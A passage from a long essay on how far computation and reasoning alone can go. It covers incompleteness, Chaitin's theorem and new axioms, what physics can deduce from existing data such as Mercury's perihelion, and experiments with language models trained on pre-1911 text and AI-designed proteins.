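2. To find out about a particular program, a computer could go through all possible texts in order of length and check each one, until it reached a valid proof that the program stops or a valid proof that it doesn't.
3. By assumption, one of those proofs exists, so the computer would always get an answer. It would then have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

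So the system must leave some program undecided. That program never stops, because if it did, a record of its steps would prove that it stops. "This program never stops" is therefore true, but the system can't prove it. The argument assumes that the system's theorems about halting are true, which is slightly stronger than assuming consistency. Rosser's version needs only consistency. Raatikainen points out in *Chaitin and Incompleteness* that Turing gave a proof of this kind in 1936.

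### Unprovable from what?

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is always about what some particular system can't prove. A statement that one system can't prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to think, as people often do, that Gödel found truths that nobody can ever prove.

Goodstein's theorem is a more interesting example. It concerns sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too. The next number comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting one, the number after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting one, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it too reaches zero, after a number of steps that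 has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that this can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Goodstein's proof used infinite quantities, which ordinary set theory has axioms for and Peano arithmetic doesn't.

The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are enough for ordinary mathematics, but by Gödel's theorem some truths about whole numbers don't follow from them. Stronger axioms would prove some of these truths, but not all.

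The limit is harder to escape for a computer in a sealed room. Even if its program adds new axioms as it runs, by whatever rule its designers chose, the program and rule together still produce one list of assertions, which another program could generate. If every assertion on the list is true, the list leaves out some truths about whole numbers, however long the computer runs.

### Strings too complex to certify

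In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a large and simple class of unprovable truths. They concern Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system can't prove of any particular string *x* that

K(*x*) > L

This is true of all but finitely many strings, since only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer and each prints at most one string.

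The proof uses a program that searches for a counterexample to the theorem. The program goes through all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and prints that string. It contains the system's axioms, a proof checker, a loop and the number L. If L is 5,000, which takes 13 bits to write, and everything else takes 4,900 bits, the program is 4,913 bits long.

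If the search succeeded, it would print a string that the system had proved to have no program of 5,000 bits or fewer. But the search program, which is 4,913 bits long, would have just printed that string. The system could also prove this from a record of the run, and would then contradict itself. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, and the search never ends. Chaitin compares the argument to Berry's paradox about the first number that nobody can name in less than a billion words, which the phrase itself seems to name.

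*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives realistic figures for ZFC. Most 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC can't prove this of any of them. Fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ of these strings has a program of 5,000 bits or less. Someone who tosses a coin 6,000 times can therefore be practically certain that the resulting string has a complexity above 5,000, but can never prove it from ZFC's axioms. Chaitin mentions coin tossing as an easy way to find truths that a formal system can't prove. These truths are not very useful, because they are about arbitrary strings.

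### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin drew a much broader lesson, which would have given the case against computation some support from mathematics itself. He hoped to weigh axioms and theorems on the same scale, so that nobody could derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. On this reading, a system fails to prove some truths because they contain more information than its axioms do.

One of Chaitin's results does fit this description. Let Ω be the probability that a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit eventually stops. Someone who knew the first N bits of Ω could decide the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. They would run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total reached the known bits. Any program of up to N bits that was still running would never stop, since stopping would push the total too high.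 A system needs about N bits of axioms to prove what the first N bits of Ω are, so the axioms must contain about as much information as the result. Chaitin describes an axiom stating these bits as useless, because deducing anything from it takes far too long.

However, the reading is wrong as a general principle. The axiom that everything equals itself implies that *n* = *n* for any number *n*. If *n* is a million random digits, this theorem has a complexity of about 3.3 million bits, while the axiom has hardly any. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) recounts a general version of this objection by Don Fallis. Any system proves infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many statements are simpler than its axioms, so nearly all the theorems are more complex.

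This is consistent with Levin's result that processing adds little information. The extra bits in "*n* = *n*" come from picking one theorem out of the whole list, just as the extra bits in a volume from the Library of Babel come from picking it out of the whole library.

Michiel van Lambalgen argued in 1989 that the complexity of axioms is a poor measure of the information in them. Raatikainen takes the criticism further in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998). In his view, Chaitin's metaphor confuses how complicated the axioms are to write down with how much complexity a theorem attributes to some string, which is like confusing the length of the word "Boston" with the city's population. Complicated axioms can also be very weak. A huge list of equations such as 7 = 7 and 12 = 12 proves less than the single axiom that everything equals itself, and ZFC seems to be easier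 to write out than some of the weaker systems of arithmetic it contains.

The constant L also doesn't measure a system's strength. Raatikainen shows that, for any ordering of programs, its smallest possible value depends on the first program that runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does. Adding a finite list of facts about particular programs to a weak system can raise its constant to match that of a system strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, even though the weak system still proves hardly any mathematics. Changing the programming language can even reduce the constant to zero for both systems. Torkel Franzén, who wrote a 2005 guide to the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem, also denied that Chaitin's conclusion follows.

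In 1992, Chaitin restricted the principle to theorems that attribute high complexity to a specific object, but Salehi observes that this merely repeats his incompleteness theorem. Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen proposed measuring a statement by its complexity minus its length, but Salehi finds that this fails too. If S is a very complex statement, "if a contradiction is true, then S" scores nearly as high as S, yet every system proves it. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, tries to defend the principle in a newer way, but according to Salehi the argument supports only a much weaker principle.

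Chaitin's theorem is sound, but it does not show that deduction is limited to the information in the axioms. A set of axioms may well prove a theorem that contains more information than the axioms themselves.

### Judging an axiom by its consequences

If existing axioms leave a question open, mathematicians can adopt new axioms to settle it. The best-known candidate is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. ZFC can neither prove nor refute it.

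Gödel thought mathematicians could have reasons for accepting an axiom that wasn't self-evident. In passages that Chaitin quotes, Gödel proposes judging such an axiom by its success. A good axiom has many consequences that people can verify without it, and it makes the proofs of those consequences much shorter. In the simplest case, it implies something about whole numbers that a computer can check up to any chosen limit. Gödel compared this to the way physicists come to accept a theory.

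In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Penelope Maddy studies how set theorists argue for axioms. She separates intrinsic reasons, which come from the idea of a set, from extrinsic ones, which "often mimic the techniques of natural science". She argues that even the accepted axioms don't all rest on intrinsic reasons, in reply to mathematicians who trust everything that follows from ZFC and dismiss further axioms as metaphysics. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, doubt that anyone has drawn the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons precisely enough, but that gives little support to the view that the old axioms are different in kind.

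This sort of support is evidence, but it can mislead. In 1982 Chaitin remarked that number theorists had more or less adopted the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. The hypothesis turned out to be true, and proving it didn't require a new axiom. The Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false, although it had also been a fruitful assumption.

But a computer can gather this evidence without any new data, by deriving an axiom's consequences, testing them on as many numbers as needed and comparing the lengths of proofs. (Gödel allowed that success in physics might also count, which would require observations.) The result is a well-supported belief but, like a logical inductor's prices, it falls short of proof.

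Mathematicians may still have some choice about which axioms to adopt. Maddy has recommended preferring axioms that make a system as strong as possible, in the sense that it can reproduce the reasoning of as many other systems as possible. This could lead to conflict, since for some statements both the statement and its denial would add strength. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, reports that no such conflict arises among the systems mathematicians have proposed for their own reasons. These systems line up in order of strength, and the strong ones agree about whole numbers even when they disagree about infinite sets. If that pattern holds, the choice between them matters for the continuum hypothesis but not for whether a program stops. Walsh adds that nobody has defined a "natural" system, and that the pattern might be an illusion caused by too few examples.

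### Turing's tower

Turing looked for a more systematic source of axioms. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Yet anyone who relies on a system presumably believes that it is consistent, and might as well add that belief as an axiom. The new system can't prove its own consistency either, so they can repeat the step:

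T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

After all the finite stages comes a stage T_ω that combines them, then T_ω+1, which adds the statement that T_ω is consistent, and so on. In 1939 Turing proved that if a program never stops, some version of T_ω+1, starting from Peano arithmetic, proves that it never stops. This seems to mean that repeatedly trusting one's own axioms is enough to solve every case of the halting problem.

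The words "some version" matter because T_ω has infinitely many axioms, so a statement about its consistency has to include a rule for listing them, and different rules give different statements. Roughly, Turing's rule lists the usual axioms as long as the program keeps running, and produces a contradiction if it ever stops. Assuming that this list is consistent therefore amounts to assuming that the program never stops. Only someone who already knew that the program never stops could recognise the list as the usual axioms. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem was "of no value" for finding things out.

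Turing conjectured that a related tower would reach every truth of arithmetic, including truths more complicated than those about halting. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but proved that it holds if each stage adds a stronger form of trust in the previous system, as *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains. Each stage then assumes that a general claim is true if the previous system proves each of its cases separately. With this principle, every truth of arithmetic has a proof at some stage of some version of the tower.

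Feferman's proof also relies on disguised lists. Walsh notes that some single routes up the tower reach every truth of arithmetic, but that identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves. If a computer chose its route by a fixed rule, it would again generate one list of theorems, and Gödel's theorem would apply to that list. Repeated trust makes a system stronger, but the theorems of Turing and Feferman get their apparent power from information hidden in the descriptions.

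### A problem too big for the universe

Computation can in principle derive everything that follows from the axioms, but much of it is out of reach in practice. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved this for WS1S, a small logical language that can describe whole numbers and finite sets of them but whose only arithmetic operation is adding one. *Computational Complexity of Ordered Sets*, a survey of such languages, classes WS1S as decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any statement in it is true. Gödel's theorem and the halting problem therefore don't prevent computation from settling these statements.

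But as Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, show, a circuit that decides every statement of up to 610 symbols needs at least

10¹²⁵ gates

Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit in the known universe. Running a smaller machine for longer wouldn't solve this, because one can unroll its run into a circuit with a copy of the machine for every tick of its clock. A computer with 10¹⁵ gates that had ticked a billion times a second since the Big Bang would unroll into fewer than 10⁴² gates.

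Unlike most claims about hard problems, Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. But it concerns deciding all the statements in their language, and many individual statements are easy. A stronger axiom can help even with questions that weaker axioms already settle, by replacing an impossible calculation with a short argument. For example, nobody could ever confirm by calculating the terms that Goodstein's sequence from 4 reaches zero, yet a proof in set theory takes only a page or two and covers every starting number. Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem shows that no such shortcut will work for all the statements in their language.

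### Can people see further?

These limits apply to human mathematicians too, unless the human mind can do something that no program can. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that it can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed his argument in books from 1989 onwards. They say that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence that the machine can't prove. They also say that we can see the sentence is true by following Gödel's reasoning, and they conclude that no machine can be equivalent to us.

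Hilary Putnam gave what became the standard reply in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as we can. To know that the sentence itself is true, a person would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has a general way of telling. Even experts have been wrong about consistency. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results wouldn't apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

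Penrose's 1994 version concludes, more cautiously, that mathematicians don't find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, a 2020 paper sympathetic to such doubts about machines, calls this the fundamental conclusion of his book. This conclusion still allows that mathematicians use an algorithm whose soundness they can't establish, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. Paul Benacerraf had similarly argued in 1967 that a person might well be a machine and be unable to find out which one. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, although they disagree about where the argument fails.

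In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable for us. He believed the first, because he thought reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer, but he accepted that his theorems didn't prove it. If he was wrong about the mind, neither people nor their computers will ever be able to prove that certain equations have no whole-number solutions, even though they have none.

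## How much about the physical world can be worked out from data already in hand?

One of the best-known results in physics came from a calculation about measurements that astronomers had made decades earlier. Physics still seems to require observation, because physicists have to find out which laws the world obeys, whereas mathematicians can choose their axioms.

### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts slightly with each orbit. Most of this shift comes from the pull of the other planets. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier showed that their pull couldn't account for all of it, and by 1882 Simon Newcomb had put the unexplained part at 43 arcseconds per century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the unexplained part takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

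On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein explained it with general relativity, his new theory, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. The theory adds the following angle, in radians, to each orbit:

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the orbit's longest diameter and *e* a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century. Astronomers at the time put the gap at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, according to Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*.

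All the numbers in the formula had been in print for years, and Einstein couldn't adjust any of them to improve the fit. The calculation gave him much better reason to believe a claim about the physical world, although nobody had made a new observation.

### Old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that ordinary probability theory can't describe how Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. Let H be general relativity and E the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Astronomers had been sure of E for more than thirty years by 1915, so it already had a probability of 1, like a proved theorem. P(H|E) was therefore equal to P(H), which means that by this measure E gave general relativity no support.

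Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein learned a different fact in November 1915, that H implies E. Only a logically omniscient reasoner would have known this before doing the calculation. Garber showed that someone can consistently be unsure of such a logical fact, so learning it can change their confidence in the theory.

Suppose Einstein gave his new equations a 20% chance of being right before he worked out their consequences for Mercury. If they were right, the answer would almost certainly fall inside the astronomers' margin of error, say with a probability of 95%. If they were wrong, it might do so 5% of the time by luck. Once the answer came out at 43, his confidence should have become

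(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

The inputs are invented, but they show how a calculation can test a theory about the world when its result could contradict that theory.

Garber's proof shows that confidence can rise in this way, but not when it should. It also fits Einstein's case better than that of a student today, who may read about the theory and its success with Mercury on the same page. Such a student never knows the orbit while still wondering whether the theory implies it, but has good reason to count the orbit as evidence.

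An earlier theory of Einstein's failed this test. In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso did the same calculation with a draft of general relativity and got 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times Mercury's entire known shift. Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside the result, but they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. Because the formula squares the Sun's mass, their answer was 100 times too large. The corrected figure was 18 arcseconds, less than half of the unexplained part of Mercury's shift.

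Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and went on working on the draft theory for more than two years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since a theory that falls short is only disappointing, whereas one that really predicted 1,800 would have had to be abandoned. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), a comment on their account, is harsher and argues that the 18 arcseconds refuted one of the draft's hypotheses. In the same notes, Einstein checked whether the draft equations held in rotating coordinates and wrongly concluded that they did. He discovered the mistake only in September 1915.

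### The armchair

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in *Einstein's Speed* that anyone who even thinks of the right theory must already have most of the evidence needed to believe it. Singling out one theory from a hundred million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, because log₂ 100,000,000 is 26.6. Another ten bits would give odds of a thousand to one in its favour. So someone with good enough reasons to single out general relativity probably already had nearly enough evidence to be confident in it.

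In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein's evidence was the other laws of physics. Nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein thought nobody should be able to tell acceleration from gravity either. Loránd Eötvös had also confirmed in 1889, to about one part in 20 million, that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Einstein looked for the simplest law of gravity that had the same character as the known laws. He was still learning from data that other people thought they had finished with.

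I would not trust the argument about bits as a guide to who is right, if it stood alone.

A sceptical physicist might object, with some justification, that people also arrive at theories by taste and luck. In 1867 William Thomson proposed that atoms are whirlpools in the ether, and good physicists worked on the idea for about twenty years because it was elegant, then gave it up. Yudkowsky replies that Einstein was right several times in a row, which luck doesn't explain well, though he concedes that history mostly records the names of people whose armchair reasoning worked.

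Yudkowsky also writes that Einstein used Mercury only at the end, and that Einstein made no mistake that needed new experimental evidence to correct. The notes of 1913 contradict the first claim, because they show Einstein testing an earlier theory on Mercury. He later listed its result of 18 arcseconds among his reasons for abandoning that theory. The second claim is better supported, because although Einstein made serious mistakes, the facts that exposed them were already recorded.

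### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky goes much further in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world full of Einsteins, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at one bit per second. The message stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Over the following decades, people use it and a few later messages to deduce the physics of the universe they came from. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted nearly all the evidence available to him. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

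He accepts that there is a limit, which he describes in terms of information theory. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. He thinks people wrongly assume that because a limit exists, it must be modest.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed reply in 2023. To get from an apple to Newton's law of gravity, one has to discover that masses attract each other, but a video of two apples falling side by side shows no sign of this. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the pull between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a nanometre. titotal's own figure for the movement is a tenth of that,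 apparently because of a mistake about the apples' mass, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

Many explanations simpler than Newton's fit what the video shows. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might attract everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal then reveals that the apple and grass illustrating the article are computer graphics, drawn by software that contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravitation.

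Three frames are an awkward number to choose, since a parabola passes through any three points at successive moments. From the apple's position alone, a viewer couldn't even check that its acceleration was constant. General relativity is far more remote. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are of the order of

GM / (rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where *M* and *r* are now the mass and radius of the Earth. This is less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, it amounts to 0.7 nanometres. A camera whose 1,080 rows of pixels cover that metre resolves about a millimetre, which is more than a million times too coarse. Averaging many measurements helps only as the square root of their number, so making up a factor of a million would take about a trillion independent measurements. Three such frames have six million pixels, most of them background. Air resistance, meanwhile, reaches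 about 2% of the apple's weight by the end of the fall, tens of millions of times the effect in question.

A defender of Yudkowsky could point instead to how the apple's skin reflects light, which depends on the laws of electromagnetism that led Einstein to special relativity. But the camera has reduced each spectrum to three numbers per pixel, and titotal points out that the viewer knows neither the temperature of the light source nor what temperature is.

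Another defence is that Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be a hypothesis, "perhaps not the dominant" one. That is fair, and titotal does read him as claiming more than he wrote. But the weaker claim makes the apple almost irrelevant. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every theory that a program could express, giving more weight to simpler ones, so it would already be considering general relativity before it saw the first frame.

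### Hidden answers and missing answers

A single frame contains about 50 million bits before compression, far more than the 27 bits needed to pick one theory out of a hundred million. The amount of data is a poor guide to how much someone could learn from it. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which would show nothing of the room despite its size.

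What counts is whether rival theories give the data different probabilities. For theories A and B and data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)]

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last factor is 1 and the video doesn't change the odds. A reasoner may still prefer Newton's theory for its simplicity, but it had that preference before watching. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination of theory by data. No amount of computing can remove it, just as none can recover an order encrypted with a one-time pad, because the information needed isn't in the data. Mercury's orbit was more like the order encrypted with RSA, because the data already contained the information and someone had to work it out.

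Data already in hand may fit two theories without showing which is right. In 1894 Asaph Hall noticed that a slight change to Newton's law could explain the unexplained part of the advance of Mercury's perihelion without a new theory. If gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, the perihelion advances by about an extra 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, which is also what general relativity gives. Mercury's perihelion alone can't decide between the two explanations, except that Hall chose his exponent to fit the advance, while Einstein's theory had no number to adjust.

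But Hall's law adds the same angle to every orbit, whatever its size. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times in a century, so its orbit should turn by about two extra arcminutes in that time. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion showed in 1903 that it doesn't, which ruled out Hall's law. Astronomers had been watching the Moon for a long time, so the information that separated these theories was also in hand, but in a different set of records.

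Even the largest physics datasets leave some questions unresolved. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) describe different combinations of cosmological parameters that produce almost identical skies. They argue that machine learning can't distinguish these combinations without another kind of measurement or a strong assumption. Cosmologists also have only one universe to observe, so they can't learn how universes vary even from data on billions of galaxies.

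Some information is lost before anyone can analyse it. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its electronics have microseconds to select which to keep. A larger model can't recover what a detector never recorded. Grosso and colleagues add that if the uncertainty in a detector's calibration is 5%, there is no benefit in cutting the statistical error to 0.1%. They conclude that performance in physics should level off in a way that has no direct parallel in language or vision, where more data and computing have kept helping.

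Reasoning can still reduce the number of measurements needed by finding where theories disagree. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, while Newton's gravity predicts half that. Physicists needed both calculations to know that photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse could help decide between the theories.

### Calculating instead of measuring

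Once people know the laws of physics, they can answer many questions about the world by calculation, as they can find a digit of pi. The mass of the proton is an example. The masses of its three quarks account for only about 1% of it, and nearly all the rest is the energy of the quarks' motion and of the field that binds them. Physicists wrote down the equations for this in the 1970s but couldn't solve them. In 2008 Stephan Dürr, Zoltán Fodor and colleagues replaced space and time with a grid of points and used supercomputers to calculate the masses of the proton and several related particles. For the proton they got 936 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), with an uncertainty of about 33 MeV. The average measured mass of the proton and neutron is 939 MeV.

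Laboratories had already measured the proton's mass far more precisely than the calculation did, so the calculation wasn't needed to learn the value. It started from three other measured masses, which fixed the quark masses and the scale of the grid. Given those three, the proton's mass could be worked out and did not have to be measured separately.

In chemistry, a calculation has even led to the correction of a measurement. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz computed the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart, and by 1968 their value was about one part in 10,000 higher than the best measured value. Gerhard Herzberg, who had made that measurement, repeated it with better equipment and in 1970 reported a result that agreed with the calculation.

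Particle physicists rely on simulation throughout their work. A long chain of random events lies between a theory and a signal in a detector, and no formula gives the probability of the outcome. So physicists simulate the chain billions of times under each theory and compare the results with the real data. Grosso and colleagues call simulation indispensable, but warn that its errors pass into everything built on it. A program trained to tell signal from background may instead learn to tell simulated data from real data. It will then fail on real collisions, even if it did well in every test on simulated ones.

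### Where calculation stops

The hydrogen molecule has only two electrons, and an exact calculation takes far more computation as electrons are added. It must include every way of distributing the electrons among a chosen set of orbitals. For water, with ten electrons and a modest set of 24 orbitals, there are 1.8 billion ways. For benzene, with 30 outer electrons and 108 orbitals, there are more than 10³⁵. Chemists therefore use approximations. One of the most trusted takes about 128 times as long when the molecule doubles in size, and it can still be wrong for some molecules, so chemists check it against experiments.

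Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls the general problem computational irreducibility. Even if you know a system's exact rules, there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do than to follow them step by step. In particle physics, for example, a full simulation of one collision in a detector takes between one and ten seconds, and an analysis may need up to ten billion collisions, or as much as 3,000 years on one processor. Neural networks that imitate the simulation run thousands of times faster, but someone has to check them against the full simulation.

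Unlimited computing would remove that obstacle, but it would not supply the starting conditions. The equations that govern the planets are about as well established as anything in science. By Jacques Laskar's estimate, though, a small error in the position of one of the inner planets grows about tenfold every ten million years. Suppose astronomers know where the Earth is to within 15 metres. After *t* million years, their error is

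15 metres × 10^(t/10)

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after ten million years and 1,500 kilometres after fifty million. After a hundred million it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the forecast can't be used to tell which side of the Sun the Earth will be on. Measuring the position a billion times better, to 15 nanometres, would extend the forecast by only 90 million years. Each extra ten million years requires another 3.3 bits of information from a telescope about where the Earth is now.

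Computation can estimate how likely different futures are, even when it can't determine which will happen. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the Solar System 2,501 times over five billion years, varying Mercury's starting orbit by less than a metre in total across the runs. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched so far that the planet could hit Venus or fall into the Sun. Nobody can work out from existing data whether the real Mercury's orbit will do the same. Under standard quantum mechanics, physicists can predict what fraction of a lump of carbon-14 will decay in the next century, but even a complete description of the present wouldn't let them calculate when a given atom will decay.

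The remaining obstacle is that the laws themselves may be incomplete. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier assumed that Newton's laws were right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the spot. He applied the same reasoning to Mercury and proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, close to the Sun. People searched for it for decades without finding it. Newton's laws did not fully account for Mercury's orbit, and Le Verrier could not have learned that from his calculations alone.

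A program can miss new physics if its designers build current physics into it too firmly. Grosso and colleagues note that a network that strictly enforces a symmetry can't reveal that nature breaks it. A network with no built-in assumptions needs far more data and may fit coincidences in the data, so designers have to choose between these risks.

### Models from before Einstein

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* report on people who have tried something similar.

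The test is easier than it sounds because much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was available by 1911. He had compared gravity with acceleration in print in 1907, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the necessary mathematics in 1900. Mercury's orbit could be used to check the theory. A model would still have to connect these and then find the correct equations, which took Einstein another four years.

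An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. The researcher then gave it descriptions of observations that puzzled physicists at that time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One output suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but didn't develop the idea. Most of the output imitated the sound of old physics books.

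Nick Levine and colleagues built a larger model, Talkie, whose training data stops at the end of 1930. The novelist Robin Sloan asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection that Claude Shannon made in 1937 and that underlies every digital computer. Although the question nearly stated the answer, Talkie's answer was that logic can't be illustrated with electricity. Sloan calls the test unfair because nobody had trained the model to reason at length.

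It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Talkie, for example, can name the American president of 1936. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, list some of the sources of such knowledge, including library stamps, editors' notes and questions that modern models write for the final stage of training. They filtered their corpus for these traces and limited the answers in that final stage to words from the old documents. They then tested their model, TypewriterLM, on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and found that it predicted the descriptions of events after 1913 less well.

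That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove a clean cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, applies a related test to annals of the years before and after 1840. Modern models predict both periods about equally well. Models trained on older text predict the later period less well than the earlier one, including a model whose training data contained the annals. A model may therefore predict text about later events poorly partly because the style is unfamiliar.

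So far these models are too weak for their failures to mean much. TypewriterLM got 43% on an easy set of school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%, while a modern model with little more than half as many parameters got 77%. Some of the gap must come from the questions' modern wording. But TypewriterLM's corpus has only 54 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of the estimated stock of public text today. Dedicated scientific papers make up just 0.13% of the corpus, and all of it is in English, although Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. A proper 1911 test would need a model that reasons as well as today's best models but knows almost none of what they know, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

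Some researchers think even that model would fail. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are good at generalising from data and at deduction, but that neither could have produced general relativity. Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and he couldn't deduce his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of it. The argument about Einstein is persuasive if only observations of gravity count. But if Yudkowsky is right that Einstein generalised from the other laws of physics, he had a good deal to generalise from, and those laws are in a language model's training data too. Zahavy also argues from a single case in the history of science, which seems like weak support for the claim that language models are incapable of abduction.

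An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues is more worrying for optimists. They trained a model on the orbits of many imaginary planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws, and then looked for the law of gravity in what it had learned. According to 张, the model had learned a separate law for each system, and every one was wrong. The data contained the answer, and Newton's law is much simpler than the laws the model learned. Mullainathan suggests judging such models on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

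### Proteins that bind

Many drugs work because a protein sticks to a particular target in the body. Whether it sticks depends on the laws of quantum mechanics, which physicists have known for a century, so in principle it can be calculated. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In the laboratory, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*.

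One way to judge the 11% success rate is to compare it with the rate for random proteins. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. If random proteins bound OpenAI's targets about as rarely, the models improved the odds ten-billionfold, or by about 33 bits per design. This is only a rough guide, because the targets are different. Such models learn from protein structures and sequences that biologists spent decades measuring, but these models took in no new measurements to produce the designs, and almost all of the search took place inside a computer.

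The laboratory adds very little information by comparison. When 11% of designs succeed, the result of one test carries about half a bit. A team that made 26 designs would have a 95% chance of at least one that binds, provided the designs succeed or fail independently. But about 23 of the designs would be useless, and without the tests the team couldn't tell which. A large enough computer could have identified the failures from the laws of physics, but in practice it is far cheaper to make the proteins and test them.

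## What would a superintelligence still need from outside?

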